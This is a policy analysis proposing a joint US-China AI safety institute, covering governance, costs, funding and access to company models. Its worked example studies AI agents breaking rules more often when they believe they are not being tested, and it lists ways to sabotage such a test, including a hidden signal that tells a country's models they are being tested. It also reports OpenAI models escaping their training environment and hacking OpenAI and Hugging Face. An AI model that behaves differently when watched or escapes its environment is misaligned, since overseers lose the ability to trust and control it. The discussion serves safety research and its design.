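*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, found that controls work much better on physical things than on information. Staff in the smallpox eradication programme could count vaccine doses and send samples to a laboratory, but nobody can count the copies of a training method or take it back once a rival has read it. A joint AI programme could control who enters a building or uses a set of chips, but it would have to decide before the research began whether a method was safe to share.

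Several arrangements from earlier international collaborations should still work for AI safety. A neutral centre could check every participant's code and data, as an outside laboratory did with smallpox vaccine. Scientific academies could hold the memberships, as they do at IIASA, so that another academy could step in if one withdrew. The experience of the crop research network suggests that the institution should also keep enough of its money free of earmarks.

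The freedom that the smallpox experts had will be harder to recreate in AI safety because the field is so important to both governments. An institution that wanted similar freedom would have to choose topics of little interest to national leaders, such as how to score a test.

### A worked design

The two rivals could set up four small centres, one each in the United States, China, Singapore and Switzerland. Each would be legally independent with its own board, like the crop research centres. If relations collapsed, the centres could carry on separately, whereas a visa dispute could leave a single shared centre without staff. The Chinese centre could belong to one of the institutions in the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the association's creation a pivotal moment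 for the country's governance of frontier AI.

A council of academies and research institutes oversees the money. The American and Chinese members have permanent seats, and the others rotate. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests a similar arrangement for the existing network's leadership, but with the United States and Britain as the probable permanent members. At the start of each five-year term, either rival can remove topics from the programme. After that, neither can stop a project because it expects to dislike the result.

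A technical committee chooses the projects. It has 12 scientists, four from each rival and four from other countries. A project needs eight votes, so four members can't block one that the other eight support. The scientists serve as individuals, although some would surely listen to their governments. The committee turns down projects that companies would fund anyway.

The secretariat is small and does no research. It pays the centres, keeps records and organizes meetings.

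#### What it might cost

No published budget fits this design, but some of its parts have prices.

| Item | Yearly cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Four centres with about 14 researchers each | $48 million | $12 million for a proposed institute of that size |
| Secretariat, committee and meetings | $4 million | The most that a US national AI institute received each year |
| Computing power | $48 million | An assumption: as much as the centres |
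| **Total** | **$100 million** | |

The first price comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an institute to study the incentives of AI companies and regulators. The price works out at about $860,000 per scholar, including overheads. Engineers who could work for a frontier developer might cost more. But according to Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, the national AI institutes in the second row each received no more than $4 million a year. At $4 million each, the four centres would cost $16 million a year. The same paper describes a mathematics centre in Banff, Canada, that hosts international workshops and received $10–12 million from three governments over five years. The $4 million a year for the secretariat and meetings looks generous by comparison.

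The $48 million for computing is the weakest estimate and could easily be several times too high or too low. It would pay for experiments on existing models and for training small ones, but not for a frontier model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimates that a European competitor to the leading companies would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, and $48 million would provide only $240 for each.

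The total is modest by the standards of big science. CERN's budget is 12 times as large, at $1.2 billion a year, according to *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign page. But Canada launched its whole AI safety institute with a $50 million commitment, according to Tech Policy Press' *Initial takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute launch*. Small groups can also have a large effect if somebody acts on their results. Frazier's example is an American institute linked to car insurers, where fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the crash tests for new cars. Insurers had a reason to support it because safer cars mean fewer claims, but AI developers don't yet have a similar reason to care what a joint institute finds.

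Staff might be harder to find than money. De Luca-Baratta put the number of full-time AI safety researchers worldwide at 300 to 400 in 2022, so 56 researchers would have been between a seventh and a fifth of the total. The field has grown since, but the centres would do less harm to other safety work if they trained new people as well as hiring experienced ones.

#### Who would pay, and in what form

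If the members copy IIASA's rule, the United States and China would each contribute a third, about $17.3 million in cash and $16 million in computing power, and the other countries would share the rest. A third is a small sum for either government, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

Contributions in kind need a common price list, which the smallpox programme lacked. The secretariat could credit every member at the same rate for an hour of computing on a given type of chip. American export rules would complicate sharing computing power, and the Chinese centre might need an exemption to use American computing power. Without an exemption, each country could run the jobs that the others sent it, and a second country could repeat a random sample to check for tampering.

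If either rival left, the programme would lose a third of its cash. The remaining members could cover one year's loss from a reserve, but building it at $5 million a year would take about three and a half years. A permanent endowment would be safer, but it would have to hold $1.3 billion to produce the programme's $52 million in cash at a 4% return, and whichever country held the money could freeze it in a crisis. Endowments also lose value. Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues report that an American-Israeli science foundation was struggling to meet rising research costs from a fund that the two governments had not increased since 1984.

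### One test from proposal to publication

The centres could, for example, study whether AI agents behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. They would write 400 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair would offer the same chance to break a rule, but one would contain clues that it is a test, such as an obviously invented company. If a model broke the rule in 12 of the tasks with clues (3%) and 36 of those without (9%), the gap would be 6 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true gap would be between about 3 and 9 points, so the model's good record on ordinary tests would be misleading.

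A rival could interfere at every stage:

| Stage | How it could block the work | What it could copy | How it could sabotage the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Strike the topic off the programme | The idea | Argue for a weak version of the test |
| Writing the tasks | Refuse visas or staff | Ways of making a test look real | Hide a signal that tells its own models they are in a test |
| Trial on open models | Withhold computing power | Instructions that get more out of an agent | Change the code or report false results |
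| Use on company models | Let its companies refuse | The tasks, for use in training | Submit a specially prepared model |
| Publication | Demand a delay | The finished method | Leak only the results that embarrass the other side |

The hidden signal is the most worrying kind of sabotage, because it would make one country's models look trustworthy when they weren't. An unused safeguard from the nuclear testing treaties could help. Each centre would write two sets of tasks, and the other side would choose which one to use and examine the spare closely. A cheat would have to hide the signal in both sets and get it past that examination. The Singapore centre could then repeat the whole trial on the same open models. False results would be fairly easy to catch there, since anyone can download the models and run the code.

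The Swiss centre would keep half of the tasks secret. If a model did much better on the published half, its developer had probably trained it on those tasks. Publishing the method also lets a developer train a model to pass without improving its behaviour elsewhere, so the centres would have to keep writing new tasks.

Tests like this can also go wrong without sabotage. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot also exceeded the limits of a safety test. The centres should therefore run agents on machines with no internet connection, even though that makes some tests less realistic.

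Either government could ask for one 60-day delay before publication, but only for types of results the members had agreed on at the start, such as a weakness that criminals could exploit immediately. If it wanted to withhold the result for longer, it would still have to give the other side a general warning.

### Models that belong to companies

The institute has the least control over the fourth stage, use on company models. Chatham House notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promised to open their models to selected safety researchers, but questions how much this means without laws behind it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) similarly finds that many AI initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Companies have good commercial reasons to be careful about granting access. Ho and colleagues list three ways a visiting researcher could take a model's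 value: copying its weights, training an imitation on its answers, or learning enough about its design to rebuild it.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI only "nearly agreed" to stress-test each other's public models, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). If two American companies couldn't settle terms for models anyone can already use, a joint institute with Chinese staff should not expect much access to unreleased ones. Company leaders do sometimes sound willing to cooperate. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as very advanced AI came close, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026).

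One option is a secure room on the company's premises, where researchers would work on its computers and leave with only approved results. This protects the weights reasonably well, but a skilled visitor would still learn something about the model's design. The company would also decide which results to approve, which creates a conflict of interest when a result is unflattering. Secure rooms could work for each country's own researchers, but admitting a rival's researchers would probably have to wait until verification methods are much better.

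Sharing the weights of older models is less sensitive, and Ho and colleagues point out that researchers who study a model's internal workings need its weights but may not need the latest version. Open models avoid the problem altogether because their weights are already public, and China could count its own as a contribution. Yang reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in February 2026 to a majority by September. American companies use them too. Safety work on these models would therefore help many people directly, although American officials might object to paying for improvements to Chinese products.

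The drawback is that the centres' research would lag behind the frontier. If open models trail the leading ones by six months and a project takes 18 months from proposal to publication, the published results will concern models two years behind the frontier. The centres could shorten the gap by switching to newer models halfway through, but would then have to repeat some of the experiments. Even so, they would study some dangers only after the leading companies had encountered them.

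A third possibility is for the joint centres to work only on methods. They would develop a test, and each country's own testing body would run it on that country's closed models. Rivals would have no access to the models, and the testers could publish whatever their governments allowed. This fits what Bessent has said about exchanging testing practices. However, neither side could be sure that the other had run the test honestly, a problem that verification research is meant to solve. Until it does, the shared test would still help each government learn more about its own companies' models.

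A joint institute would probably do best to conduct its research on open models, leave closed models to national testing bodies, and use secure rooms only if trust improves. This design would let the institute start without asking any company for its secrets, but it would give up the chance to see new dangers first.

But even an institute that only develops methods needs good models to help with its research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, so the exact number may be inaccurate. If the trend is real, though, researchers without the best models will fall behind in every kind of AI research, including safety.

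Access to a model as an assistant is easier to grant, since it doesn't require the model's weights. The American centre could buy it. The Chinese centre would depend on what American companies and export rules allowed, and might have to rely on Chinese models that are some months behind. The members could route all joint work through the Singapore centre, where both sides would use the same tools, but American companies would have to agree to that as well.
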